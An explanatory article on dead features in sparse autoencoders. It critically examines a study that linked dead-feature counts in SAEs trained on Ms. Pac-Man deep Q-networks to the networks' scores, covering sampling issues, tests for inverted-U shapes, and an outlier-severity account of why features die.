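# Dead features in sparse autoencoders and the performance of the networks they are trained on

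## What a dead feature is and how dead features are counted

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained on the internal activity of another network to express that activity as a combination of a few items, called features, from a long list. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can recognise, such as text in Arabic script or, in a video game, the moment after the player picks up a power-up. Dead features are those that never activate on any input researchers try. Most of the literature treats them as waste because they take up room in the list and describe nothing.

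*Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness* (DuPlessie, 2026) proposed that the number of dead features in an SAE might indicate how well the underlying network performs. The study trained one SAE on each of 24 deep Q-networks that played Ms. Pac-Man, and the SAEs of the best-scoring networks tended to have a moderate number of dead features. A deep Q-network (DQN) takes in the state of a game, here the screen image, and estimates how much future reward each possible move would bring. The player makes the move with the highest estimate, and training moves the estimates closer to the rewards that follow.

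### Activations, superposition and width

A neural network passes each input through layers of simple units called neurons, each of which outputs a number. The numbers from one layer form an activation vector. The layer that DuPlessie studied has 512 neurons, so it turns each game screen into a list of 512 numbers. These numbers are often hard to interpret one at a time, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an early demonstration of SAEs from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

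The usual explanation is superposition. A space of 512 dimensions has only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more directions that are nearly perpendicular. A network that represents each concept with a direction, instead of a neuron, can therefore represent more concepts than it has neurons, and each neuron then takes part in many concepts. Overlapping directions interfere with each other when both concepts are present, but this interference stays low while concepts are sparse, meaning that any given concept is irrelevant to most inputs. Researchers have demonstrated superposition in small artificial models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a hypothesis for large networks, and it remains one.

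An SAE is wider than its input because undoing superposition requires more directions than there are neurons. Bricken and colleagues tried widths from 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons, and DuPlessie used 2,048 features, four times the size of the layer. The width is a guess, because nobody knows in advance how many concepts a layer represents, and the network may not have enough of them to use every feature.

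### One input through a TopK autoencoder

Each feature has a row of an encoder matrix E that detects it and a column of a decoder matrix D that is its direction in activation space. DuPlessie used the TopK form of SAE. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues adapted this form from earlier work and applied it to language models at OpenAI in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). A TopK SAE processes an activation vector x in five steps.

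1. Subtract a learned constant vector, the bias b, which leaves x − b.
2. Encode the result, which gives every feature a score: a = E(x − b).
3. Keep the k largest scores and set all the others to zero: z = TopK(a).
4. Decode, by adding up the directions of the kept features in proportion to their scores and putting the bias back: x̂ = Dz + b.
5. Measure the error as the sum of squared differences: L = ‖x − x̂‖².

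Training adjusts E, D and b to make L small over many activations. Implementations usually keep a score only if it is both positive and among the k largest. The number k is much smaller than the width. DuPlessie kept 50 of 2,048 features on each input, and *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) uses public SAEs that keep 16 of 32,768. The Anthropic SAEs mentioned above have no fixed k. They keep every positive score, and their training penalizes the total amount of activation to limit how many scores are positive.

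In a toy example, an SAE with k = 1 has four features and reconstructs the activations of two neurons. Its bias is (1, 1), and its encoder and decoder both use the feature directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting the bias from the activation (3, 1.5) gives (2, 0.5), whose dot products with the four directions are the scores 2, 0.5, −2 and 1.6. The SAE keeps only feature 1, which has the largest score, and returns (1, 1) + 2 × (1, 0) = (3, 1). The reconstruction is off by 0.5 on the second neuron, so the squared error is 0.25. The table adds three more inputs.

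| Activation | Minus bias | Scores of features 1 to 4 | Kept | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1.5) | (2, 0.5) | 2, 0.5, −2, 1.6 | 1 | (3, 1) | 0.25 |
| (1.5, 3) | (0.5, 2) | 0.5, 2, −0.5, 1.9 | 2 | (1, 3) | 0.25 |
| (4, 1) | (3, 0) | 3, 0, −3, 1.8 | 1 | (4, 1) | 0 |
| (2, 2) | (1, 1) | 1, 1, −1, 1.4 | 4 | (1.84, 2.12) | 0.04 |

Features 3 and 4 have not activated on any of the first three inputs. Feature 3 has never had a positive score, while feature 4 has had one every time, but another feature has always scored higher. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, call the first condition dead-by-ReLU, after the function that sets negative numbers to zero, and the second dead-by-TopK. On the fourth input, feature 4 scores highest and activates, so the number of live features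 rises from two to three even though the SAE has not changed.

### Dead, live and nearly dead

A dead feature is one that activates on no input in a stated sample, while a live feature activates at least once. The live count is the width, or total number of features, minus the number of dead features. When the width increases, the dead share and the live count can both rise. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on one language model and found roughly 2%, 35% and 65% of them dead. By subtraction, the live count still grew, from about 1 million to 2.7 million and then 11.7 million. A dead share is therefore hard to interpret without the width. Even at a fixed width, it varies widely between underlying networks, from under 5% to over 95% in the models that Simon and colleagues compared.

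Dead features are also different from neurons that stop activating in the underlying network. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) reports that the number of such neurons can differ between two networks that learned equally well.

Many features fall between dead and plainly alive. Bricken and colleagues define a feature's density as the fraction of inputs on which it activates. In their main SAE, 168 of 4,096 features were dead across 100 million examples, and another 292 activated on fewer than one example in a million. They called this second group the ultralow density cluster, found almost none of it interpretable, and suspected it was a by-product of SAE training. Templeton, Batson and Henighan reported in *Dying Features in Dictionary Learning* that the cluster can contain most of the features in very wide SAEs.

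The number of dead features can vary greatly with the definition a researcher uses. Neel Nanda replicated the Anthropic work on another small language model and reported in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* that none of the 16,384 features was truly dead, but about 60% activated on fewer than one input in 10,000. That SAE therefore has nearly ten thousand dead features under a looser definition and none under the strict one. A commenter on the post suggested that such features are slowly dying, because training changes a feature only when it activates, so the rarer its activations become, the more slowly it fades. The Anthropic results fit this guess, since longer training killed more of the ultralow density features. Bricken and colleagues also warn that some features are dead for practical purposes but aren't included in the dead count.

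Features can also activate too often. DuPlessie treats a feature as too dense to be interpretable if it activates on more than roughly 10% of inputs, and as too rare below roughly 0.1%, a far higher minimum than Anthropic's one in a million. In a TopK SAE, dead features raise the average density of the live ones, because k features activate on every input however many are alive. With 2,048 live features and k = 50, the average density is 2.4%. If three-quarters of the features die, the remaining 512 account for the same 50 activations per input, and their average density rises to 9.8%, just below DuPlessie's upper limit.

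### The sample behind the word "never"

Because no one can test an SAE on every possible input, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) defines a dead feature as one that never fires across the evaluation set. The other studies do the same, with sets of very different sizes. Gao and colleagues used 10 million tokens (words or fragments of words), following Templeton and colleagues. Bricken and colleagues used 100 million examples for their published count. During training, they reset any feature that had been silent for 12,500 steps of 8,192 activations each, or about 102 million activations. DuPlessie counted dead features across 2,500 games.

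A rare feature can be counted as dead because the sample was too small. If a feature activates on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it never activates in a sample of N independent inputs is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. For a feature that activates on one input in a million, the chance in a sample of one million is e^(−1), or about 37%. In an SAE with a hundred such features, about 37 would be wrongly counted as dead. A sample of three million inputs reduces the chance of missing such a feature to 5%.

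| Independent inputs | Work that uses a window of this size | Chance of missing a one-in-a-million feature |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Simon and colleagues, as an example in their formula | 90% |
| 1 million | none of the studies above | 37% |
| 10 million | Templeton and colleagues; Gao and colleagues | 0.005% |
| 100 million | Bricken and colleagues | practically zero |

The 2,500 games have no row because the number of inputs varies from game to game. At an illustrative 400 screens per game, they would come to one million inputs. But a network that survives longer produces more screens, so its SAE is tested on more inputs and fewer of its rare features are mistaken for dead ones. The screens also come from the network's own play, so a feature for a part of the maze that the network never visits will count as dead even if it would respond there.

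Game screens are also not independent. DuPlessie queried the network only on every fifth frame because neighbouring frames are almost identical, but even these frames often come from the same few seconds of play. Suppose a feature activates on one input in a million overall, but always in runs of ten consecutive screens. A sample of a million screens then contains a tenth of a run on average, and the chance of missing the feature is about 90%, compared with 37% if activations were independent. For a situation that arises at most once in a game, the effective sample size is the number of games. If the situation occurs in one game out of 2,500, a test of 2,500 independent games will miss it 37% of the time. Text has the same problem on a smaller scale, and Bricken and colleagues shuffled their training data so that each batch mixed tokens from many different passages.

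DuPlessie acknowledges that the method probably slightly overstates the number of dead features, but argues that this does little harm because a feature rare enough to be mistaken for dead is too rare to interpret anyway. This is a fair defence in a study of which features people can understand, but a weaker one when the count is used to predict the score, because the size of the error may vary between networks and may correlate with how long each network survives.

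### Three meanings of performance

Papers on SAEs use words like "performance" and "quality" to mean several things. One is reconstruction error, L above, which researchers often express as a share of the variance in the activations. The public SAEs that Li examined most closely leave 12.5% and 14.8% of the variance unexplained at the two layers they cover.

Another is how useful the features are, meaning whether they match recognisable concepts and whether switching one off has a limited and intelligible effect. Good reconstruction does not ensure this. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by keeping a separate feature for every possible activation, but would explain nothing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a less extreme version of the problem in artificial data built from 16,384 known features. The SAE design that recovered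 those features best reconstructed the data poorly, while another design improved its reconstruction by exploiting the noise from superposition, without learning the true features.

The remaining meaning of "performance" is the underlying network's score at its own task, which for a Ms. Pac-Man player is the average number of points per game. Measuring it requires no SAE. It is easy to confuse with the quality of the SAE because one common test judges an SAE by how much worse the network performs when the SAE's reconstructions replace the network's activations. When Gao and colleagues ran this test on GPT-4 with their largest SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget.

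Features can even score well on interpretability when the underlying network is useless. Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights of their trained language model, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. They then ran an automated test of how well a written explanation predicts a feature's activity. The shuffled model's features had a higher median score than the intact model's, largely because many of them responded to a single token and were easy to explain. Human scoring favoured the intact model. DuPlessie's claim concerns only the network's game score, which a count taken from the SAE is supposed to predict.

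## The Ms. Pac-Man study and the strength of its evidence

DuPlessie did this work in PRIMES, a research programme at MIT, and published it through UniReps, a workshop on how neural networks represent information. DuPlessie's copy on MIT's website describes the design and results in detail, and has the same title and abstract as the version in the workshop proceedings.

### Twenty-four networks with one design

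All 24 DQNs share one architecture. The input is a single colour image of 210 by 160 pixels. It passes through three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, and then three fully connected layers with 512, 512 and 9 neurons. The nine outputs are the estimated rewards for the nine joystick positions. The network has no memory, so each move depends only on the current screen. It has fewer than 880,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). DuPlessie kept it small so that the number of features would be manageable, accepting that a larger network would score higher.

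Each network trained for 20,000 games. The ghosts' movements in this version of Ms. Pac-Man depend only on the player's earlier moves, so a network could do well by memorising one lucky sequence. To prevent this, DuPlessie made the game repeat the previous action a quarter of the time. The training program also chose some moves at random, 15% at the start and 3.75% from the halfway point onwards.

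Each trained network then played another 20,000 games, with the repeated actions but without the random ones, which supplied the activations for its SAE. Each SAE read the second of the two 512-neuron layers, immediately before the outputs, and had 2,048 features with k = 50. DuPlessie counted the live features over 2,500 games. Many features made sense on inspection. Feature 748, for example, activates on 7.97% of screens, most strongly when the player is leaving the bottom-right corner with a power-up, and it steers the player up or left, away from an area where few points remain. A large minority of the features that looked promising had no clear interpretation, and at least one, feature 63, combined two purposes.

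The networks' average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411 points. About 70–85% of the features in each SAE were dead, leaving roughly 300 to 600 live ones. DuPlessie calls the share of dead features abnormally high, since earlier work found that dead and ultralow density features together made up 10–50% of an SAE in some settings. Seventeen of the 24 SAEs had fewer than 512 live features, or less than one for each neuron in the layer.

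DuPlessie had already found a high share of dead features in an earlier paper, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, which trained one DQN and one SAE with the same settings. The DQN averaged 2,227 points, and about 80% of the SAE's features were dead over 1,000 games, leaving about 410 live. Live features were not necessarily useful for scoring. When DuPlessie (2024) presented the work that October, one example was a feature that activates strongly when Ms. Pac-Man has already died and no move can help.

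### The reported peak

DuPlessie expected networks with more live features to play better, because more features might reflect more complex reasoning. The plot of the 24 networks showed this only up to a point. The SAEs with the fewest live features tended to belong to the worst players, but so did those with the most, and the best players tended to lie in between. DuPlessie fitted a quadratic curve, which has the form

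score = α + βx + γx²,

where x is the live count. A negative γ bends the curve downwards. The fit had an R² of 0.332, meaning that the curve accounts for 33.2% of the variance in scores among these networks. The adjusted R², which allows for the flexibility of the curve, was 0.268. An F-test gave F = 5.21 and p = 0.0146.

DuPlessie's May 2025 slides, *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models*, report the same fit, with 400–550 live features in the best networks. DuPlessie proposes that this may be the "true" or "optimal" number for the task and the size of the network. Other possibilities listed in the slides are that the networks might have a strong bias against superposition, which would keep the count near the layer's 512 neurons, or that the SAEs might be failing to generalise.

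The range of 400–550 covers about half of the span from 300 to 600. If most SAEs have middling counts, most of the best networks will too, even if count and score are unrelated. If 12 of the 24 networks fell in the range, the three best would all fall there by chance 11% of the time. With 16 networks in the range, this would happen 28% of the time. The case for a peak therefore depends on whether networks outside the range score worse, and by how much.

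### What the F-test compares

An F-test of this kind compares the fitted curve with a flat line at the average score. The quadratic has two coefficients besides the constant, β and γ, and 24 networks minus three estimated coefficients leave 21 degrees of freedom. The slides give R² to four decimal places, as 0.3316, so

F = (R² / 2) / ((1 − R²) / 21) = 0.1658 / 0.03183 = 5.21.

With two coefficients under test, the p-value is (1 − R²)^(21/2), which comes to 0.0146. Both results match the published ones, which confirms that the null hypothesis is that β and γ are both zero.

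Rejecting that hypothesis is evidence that score and live count are related in some way. This evidence carries some weight because the networks share an architecture, a training length, an SAE width and a value of k, so differences in these settings can't explain the result. But the test doesn't distinguish a rise and fall from a steady trend. If scores had risen or fallen in a straight line with the live count, a quadratic fit with the same R² would have given the same F and the same p. One of the slides describes a steady trend, in which fewer dead features imply a worse player in Ms. Pac-Man, while the paper describes a rise and then a fall, and the F-test supports both descriptions equally.

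A test of curvature asks how much the squared term adds to a straight line:

F = (R² of the quadratic − R² of the line) / ((1 − R² of the quadratic) / 21),

with 1 and 21 degrees of freedom. For significance at the usual 5% level, F must exceed 4.32, so the squared term must add at least 0.138 to R². The straight line must therefore have an R² below about 0.19, which corresponds to a correlation of less than 0.44 between count and score. DuPlessie does not report the fit of a straight line. The description of poor players at both ends of the plot suggests that it would be weak, and in that case the squared term may well be significant, but the published F-test does not settle this.

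The psychology paper *The association between personal interest and critical thinking* shows how the results can be separated. It relates people's interest in a proposed bridge to how well they reason about it. The joint test gave F = 5.28, almost the same as DuPlessie's, and a separate test of the squared term gave F = 5.61 and p = 0.020. But the fitted curve peaked at a level of interest higher than any in the data, so within the data it only rose, at a slowing rate.

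### How much of the score the count explains

R² is itself an estimate, and 24 networks do not pin it down well. SAS's *The distribution of the R-square statistic* (2024) gives a textbook formula for its standard error, with n observations and k predictors (here k is 2, for x and x², and has nothing to do with TopK):

SE = √[ 4R²(1 − R²)²(n − k − 1)² / ((n² − 1)(n + 3)) ].

For R² = 0.332 and n = 24, the standard error is about 0.13. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.08 to 0.59, so the live count could account for less than a tenth of the variance in scores or for more than half. This interval is only a guide, because the formula assumes that R² varies symmetrically around its true value, and SAS advises against using it with fewer than about 60 degrees of freedom, almost three times as many as here. For small samples, SAS suggests a bootstrap, which here would mean repeatedly drawing 24 networks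 at random from the 24, with repeats allowed, refitting the curve each time and measuring how much R² varies.

The estimate is also biased upwards, because a flexible curve always fits some of the noise. A quadratic fitted to 24 networks whose scores were unrelated to their counts would have an average R² of 2/23, or about 0.09. The adjusted figure of 0.268 corrects for this and is the better estimate.

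The live count only modestly improves predictions of a network's score. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a range of 358 to 2,411 among 24 networks implies a standard deviation of about 530 points, which is the typical error from guessing the average for every network. With an adjusted R² of 0.268, predictions from the live count would typically be off by about 450 points. This helps little in judging a single network, especially as having it play a few games would show its score directly. The result is interesting for what it might reveal about the networks, and for that the shape of the curve matters more than the size of R².

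### A curve that bends without a decline

A significant squared term would show that a curve fits better than a straight line, but the scores might still never fall. Suppose networks improve as the number of live features rises to 450, and additional live features make no difference. The table gives invented scores for five such networks and the quadratic that fits them best.

| Live features | Invented score | Fitted score |
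|---|---|---|
| 300 | 500 | 543 |
| 375 | 1,500 | 1,429 |
| 450 | 2,000 | 1,957 |
| 525 | 2,000 | 2,129 |
| 600 | 2,000 | 1,943 |

The quadratic fit declines by almost 200 points between 525 and 600 live features, where the invented scores are exactly level. A quadratic cannot rise and then stay flat, so a curve that bends to follow the steep rise on the left must later fall. The fit still looks excellent because it explains 98% of the variance, its squared term is significant (p = 0.03), and it peaks at about 524 live features, well inside the data.

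*Thirty-somethings are Shrinking and Other U-Shaped Challenges* (Nelson and Simonsohn, 2014) drew attention to this problem in psychology and economics, where researchers routinely took a significant squared term as proof of a U or an inverted U. It discussed a study of whether sports teams can have too much talent, which had reported an inverted U for both basketball and soccer, each with a significant squared term. When the study's researchers fitted separate lines to the teams below and above the supposed peak, the decline was significant in basketball (p = 0.026) but not in soccer (p = 0.53).

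A more recent case shows that a steep rise at the low end of a curve can produce a false decline at the high end. Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, reanalysed a survey of 188 workers that had found an inverted U between their use of AI and their creativity as rated by their supervisors. On a scale from 1 to 7, 38% of the AI-use ratings lay between 1 and 2, and less than 10% between 6 and 7. When Simonsohn removed the workers who used AI least, the decline disappeared, even though every worker at the high end was still in the data.

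The same could happen with the DQNs. If a few networks learned little and had low live counts, they would create a steep rise on the left of the plot, and the fitted curve could turn down on the right even if performance did not decline among the networks there. The data would then show a plateau, which would mean that additional live features do no harm, rather than a true peak, which would mean that they accompany worse play.

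### Testing the slope at both ends

*With or Without U?* (Lind and Mehlum, 2007; journal version 2010) derives a test for a U shape, building on earlier work by the statistician Sasabuchi. An inverted U must rise at the low end of the data and fall at the high end, so the test checks the slope at both ends. For the quadratic, the slope at any count x is β + 2γx, and the procedure for an inverted U is as follows.

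1. Fit the quadratic and choose an interval, normally from the lowest observed count to the highest.
2. Compute the slope at the lowest count and test whether it is greater than zero.
3. Compute the slope at the highest count and test whether it is less than zero.
4. Accept an inverted U only if both one-sided tests succeed. The p-value of the whole test is the larger of the two.

The standard error of each slope depends on the uncertainty in the estimates of β and γ and the correlation between them. An equivalent method is to compute a 90% confidence interval for the peak, −β/(2γ), and check that the whole interval lies within the range of the data. Lind and Mehlum recommend Fieller's exact interval because the common approximation can be very inaccurate in small samples.

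Lind and Mehlum's own example is the Kuznets curve, the idea that inequality first rises and then falls as countries grow richer. They used 232 observations from 29 countries. Both coefficients were significant, with t-values of 2.77 and 2.89, but the decline at the highest income had a t-value of only 1.85 and a p-value of about 0.03. The results still supported an inverted U, but less strongly than the coefficients had suggested. Lind and Mehlum also discuss a paper that tested the two coefficients jointly, as DuPlessie did, and call that test "not particularly relevant when looking for a U shape".

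The test requires either the coefficients and their standard errors or the 24 pairs of counts and scores, and DuPlessie's text gives neither. The test's result can still be calculated for different fits of the straight line, assuming that the live counts are evenly spaced between the lowest and the highest and that the line slopes upwards. The quadratic's R² is 0.3316 in every row.

| R² of a straight line | Added by the squared term | p-value of the squared term | p-value of a decline at the highest count |
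|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.013 | 0.022 |
| 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.026 | 0.048 |
| 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.055 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

If the line sloped downwards instead, the last column would apply to the rise at the lowest count. All five rows are compatible with the published R², F and p-value, but only the first three pass the test for an inverted U. DuPlessie's description of the plot fits the upper rows better, so an inverted U would be a reasonable guess if the true relation were quadratic.

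That condition is the method's weak point. Simonsohn (2017) argues in *Two-lines* that the test is valid only for relations that really are quadratic, which researchers rarely have grounds to assume. In Simonsohn's simulations, the test often found U shapes where there were none, and under realistic conditions it could classify a logarithm, which always rises, as an inverted U every time. The same fault appears in the invented networks above if there are two at each of the five counts instead of one. The supposed decline at 600 features then passes Lind and Mehlum's test with a p-value below 0.001, even though no score falls.

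### Two separate lines

Simonsohn's alternative replaces the quadratic with two straight lines, one fitted to the low counts and the other to the high counts. The test supports an inverted U only if the first line rises, the second falls and both slopes are significant. A straight line estimates the average slope in its region even when the true relation is curved, so the test does not require knowing the shape of the curve. For the invented networks, it correctly finds no inverted U, because a line through the scores from 450 features upwards is level.

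The difficulty is choosing where to divide the data. In 2014 Nelson and Simonsohn split it at the peak of the quadratic, but Simonsohn later compared ways of choosing the break and found this one the worst. Its replacement is called the Robin Hood procedure because it takes data from the stronger line and gives it to the weaker one. Simonsohn's program, *Two-Lines Test of U-Shapes*, tests for a suspected inverted U in these steps.

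1. Fit a smooth, flexible curve to all the data.
2. Find the highest point of this curve within the middle 80% of the x-values.
3. Mark the flat region around it, meaning all the x-values in that middle part where the curve comes within one standard error of its highest point.
4. Split the data at the median of the flat region, fit a line to each side and record the test statistics of the two slopes, z₁ on the left and z₂ on the right, ignoring their signs.
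5. Move the split to the point that has a share z₂/(z₁ + z₂) of the flat region's x-values below it.
6. Fit the two lines again, without requiring them to meet, and test both slopes.

If z₁ is 4 and z₂ is 1, the share in step 5 is 0.2. The split moves to the left, and the weaker line on the right gains data. The lines do not have to meet because each only estimates the average slope on its side. Forcing them to meet would let the data on one side influence the slope on the other, which is the problem with the quadratic.

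Simonsohn has corrected the test once, after Yair Heller found that it gave false positives about 20% of the time when the data were noisier on one side than on the other. Heller told the statistician Andrew Gelman, who passed the example on. The corrected test uses robust standard errors, which do not assume equal noise throughout. In his blog post *Post-publication review succeeds again!* (2017), Gelman reports the exchange and says he does not accept the framework of hypothesis tests and false-positive rates that both sides used. A reader who agrees with him could still ask for a plot of the 24 networks with a smooth curve and an uncertainty band, and judge from the band's width whether the right-hand side falls.

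Nobody has published a two-lines test of the DQN data, and 24 networks is a small sample for one. With 12 networks on each side, each line would need a correlation of about 0.58 in magnitude between count and score to reach significance in an ordinary test. A split at 512 live features would leave 17 networks on the left and at most seven on the right, where the correlation would have to reach about −0.75. The data could therefore fail the test even if the hump is real, so a failure would not settle the question. A pass would be much stronger evidence for the hump than the published F-test.

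### The few networks at the high end

The evidence that performance declines past the peak comes from very few networks. At most seven SAEs have more than 512 live features, and according to the slides, some of the best players have SAEs with as many as 550. Only networks above that number could show the decline, so there are probably fewer than seven of them.

The networks with the lowest and highest live feature counts also have the most influence on a fitted quadratic. With 24 evenly spaced counts, raising the last network's score by 100 points would lift the curve at that point by about 32 points, compared with about 9 for a network in the middle. The outermost networks have even more influence if the counts thin out towards the ends. A single network that trained badly and happened to have a high live count could make the curve peak when scores otherwise level off.

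Cook's distance is a standard measure of how far all the fitted values move when one observation is left out. The study of interest and reasoning reports it for its participants, but DuPlessie's paper does not report it. A simpler check would be to refit the curve 24 times, leaving out a different network each time, and see whether the peak stays in place and the right-hand side still falls. This would take minutes with the data at hand.

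The sample size for the relation between count and score is 24, because each of the 24 networks contributes one count and one score. Each count is based on 2,500 games, for a total of 60,000, but more games per network would not increase the sample size.

### Choosing the curve and predicting new networks

The p-value of 0.0146 is valid only if the researcher decided to fit a quadratic before seeing the data. DuPlessie expected a rising relation, and the paper calls the link between dead features and performance surprising and mentions no plan made in advance. The shape of the plot probably suggested the curve. This is a normal way to discover something, but it makes the p-value too small, because chance produces many shapes and a researcher can fit whichever one appears. *Calibrating p-values in ‘flexible’ piecewise regression models* (2014) describes a similar problem with bent lines. Analysts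 who try every possible breakpoint and keep the best one find bends in straight relations more often than their stated error rate implies.

The size of the correction depends on how many analyses DuPlessie would have been willing to report. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by that number. Three candidates, such as a line, a quadratic and a line with a bend, would raise 0.0146 to 0.044, and a fourth would raise it to 0.058, above the usual threshold of 0.05. DuPlessie also reports trying several architectures and training settings and presenting the most effective ones. The stated aims were accuracy and interpretability, so there is no sign that the search favoured a hump, but readers cannot tell whether the relation holds under the rejected settings.

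*False-Positive Citations* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2018) argues that experimental psychology can be trusted only if researchers fully disclose their methods, share their data and, above all, preregister their analyses. Researchers who found a hump by looking at 24 networks could preregister it as a prediction for the next 24.

New networks would also test whether the word "predict" in the paper's title is justified. DuPlessie measured the curve's fit on the same networks that determined its shape, and a curve nearly always fits new data less well. Errors in the three estimated coefficients add roughly 3/24, or 12.5%, to the variance of the prediction errors. After this allowance, the expected R² for new networks with similar counts is about 0.18, and lower still if the curve's shape is partly due to chance. DuPlessie could estimate this figure without training more networks by predicting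 each network's performance from a curve fitted to the other 23.

The network from the 2024 paper is the closest thing to a case from outside the study. It has about 410 live features and averages 2,227 points, which puts it inside the range that the slides give for the best players. But DuPlessie does not say whether it is one of the 24 networks in the study, and its feature count comes from 1,000 games, which would miss more rare features than 2,500 games would. One strong player with a middling count is also as consistent with a plateau as with a peak.

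## Why features die and what else changes the count

A dead share of 70–85% would be high for a language model but ordinary for some other networks. Simon and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with the same width, the same k and the same range of learning rates on networks that process text, images, proteins and DNA. Almost no features died on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins. Within ESM3, a language model for protein sequences, the share fell from over 80% in the early layers to under 20% in later ones. Because the SAEs had the same settings, the differences had to come from the networks' activations, and the main cause was the average activation.

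### A constant part and a varying part

Before training, the bias of a standard SAE is zero and each feature's row of the encoder is a random direction w. The feature's score on an activation x is the dot product w · x. If μ is the average activation over all inputs, this score has two parts:

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ).

Only the second part varies with the input, so if the first part is much larger, the feature's behaviour hardly depends on the input.

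Suppose one neuron outputs about 1,000 on every input, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A feature that gives the first neuron a weight of 0.01 gets a constant +10 in its score. The rest of the score is typically about 1 in size, too small to bring the total below zero, so the feature activates on every input. A feature with a weight of −0.01 gets a constant −10 and never activates. Only features with a weight close to zero for that neuron respond to differences between inputs.

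A large negative constant part makes a feature dead-by-ReLU, like feature 3 in the earlier toy example. A small positive constant part can make a feature dead-by-TopK, because the features with the largest constant parts take the top k places on every input.

### Outlier severity and the two formulas

Simon and colleagues measure the imbalance with a ratio they call outlier severity:

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖.

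Here σ is the list of the neurons' standard deviations, and double bars mean a vector's length. This γ is unrelated to the coefficient in DuPlessie's quadratic. For example, two neurons with averages of 6 and 8 and standard deviations of 3 and 4 have γ = 10/5 = 2.

The share of features that are dead before training follows from γ in four steps.

1. In a layer with d neurons, the constant parts of randomly chosen features follow roughly a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d.
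2. The varying part of a single feature also follows roughly a bell curve from input to input, with a standard deviation of ‖σ‖/√d.
3. Over N inputs, the varying part rises to about C of its standard deviations at most, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N). Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For 100,000 inputs, C is 4.26.
4. A feature therefore stays negative on all N inputs if its constant part is below −C‖σ‖/√d. Dividing this limit by the standard deviation from step 1 gives −C/γ.

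The resulting formula is

P(dead-by-ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ).

The number of neurons cancels out, so the formula applies to layers of any size.

In a TopK SAE, a feature must also reach the top k. When γ is large, almost the same k features win on every input, and the score needed to join them is nearly fixed. It lies t standard deviations above zero on the bell curve of constant parts, where t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n) and n is the width. Replacing zero with this higher bar gives

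P(dead-by-TopK) = Φ(t − C/γ).

This second share includes the first, because a feature that never scores above zero never reaches the bar. As γ grows, the first share approaches 50%, since half of all random directions point away from the average. The second approaches 1 − k/n, which leaves only k features alive. At low γ, different features reach the bar on different inputs, so the formula for the second share is accurate only when γ exceeds about 3.

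### How well γ matches real networks

Simon and colleagues first used artificial activations, where they could set γ themselves. The number of dead features rose steadily with γ, whether they changed it through the average or the spread. They then measured γ and the initial dead share in 454 layers from 19 models. The rank correlation between the two was 0.82 for dead-by-ReLU and 0.89 for dead-by-TopK. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the layers by γ and by dead share gives the same order.

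These are high correlations for formulas with no fitted parameters, and together with the artificial data they make a good case that the mechanism is real. The 454 combinations are not independent tests, however, because neighbouring layers of a model have similar activations. The correlations are also for SAEs before training, while most published dead counts, including DuPlessie's, come from trained ones.

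The result depends on how one measures γ. In some networks, particularly those that process images, activations differ greatly in size from one input to the next. These differences inflate σ and make γ look too small, but they do not change which features win, because multiplying an activation by a positive number multiplies all its scores equally. Simon and colleagues therefore rescaled the activations to a common size before computing γ. Without this step, the correlation within one vision model, DINOv3-7B, was −0.61, the reverse of the expected pattern.

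The formulas also assume that very large deviations from the average are as rare as on a bell curve. In layer 29 of ESM3 they are more common. Over 100,000 inputs, the varying part of a typical feature reached 8 standard deviations instead of the expected 4.3. Deviations this large bring some features that the formula counts as dead above zero. In the layers most affected, the true share of dead-by-ReLU features was 5–15% lower than the formula gives.

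### The formulas at the Ms. Pac-Man settings

The next table applies the formulas to an SAE with 2,048 features and k = 50, the settings DuPlessie used. These settings give t = 1.97. Neither DuPlessie nor Simon and colleagues made this calculation, which uses the constant of 4.26 for 100,000 inputs.

| γ | Never above zero | Dead in total | Live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1% | 2,030 |
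| 2 | 2% | 44% | 1,150 |
| 3 | 8% | 71% | 600 |
| 4 | 14% | 82% | 370 |
| 5 | 20% | 87% | 270 |
| 10 | 34% | 94% | 130 |

The first two rows are rough because the formula for the total is inaccurate at low γ. A dead share of 70–85%, as in the 24 Ms. Pac-Man SAEs, corresponds to γ between about 3.0 and 4.6. With a million inputs, C is 4.75 and the range of γ becomes 3.3 to 5.1. A difference of about 50% in γ would therefore move an untrained SAE from one end of DuPlessie's range of live counts to the other, even if the underlying networks represented equally many concepts.

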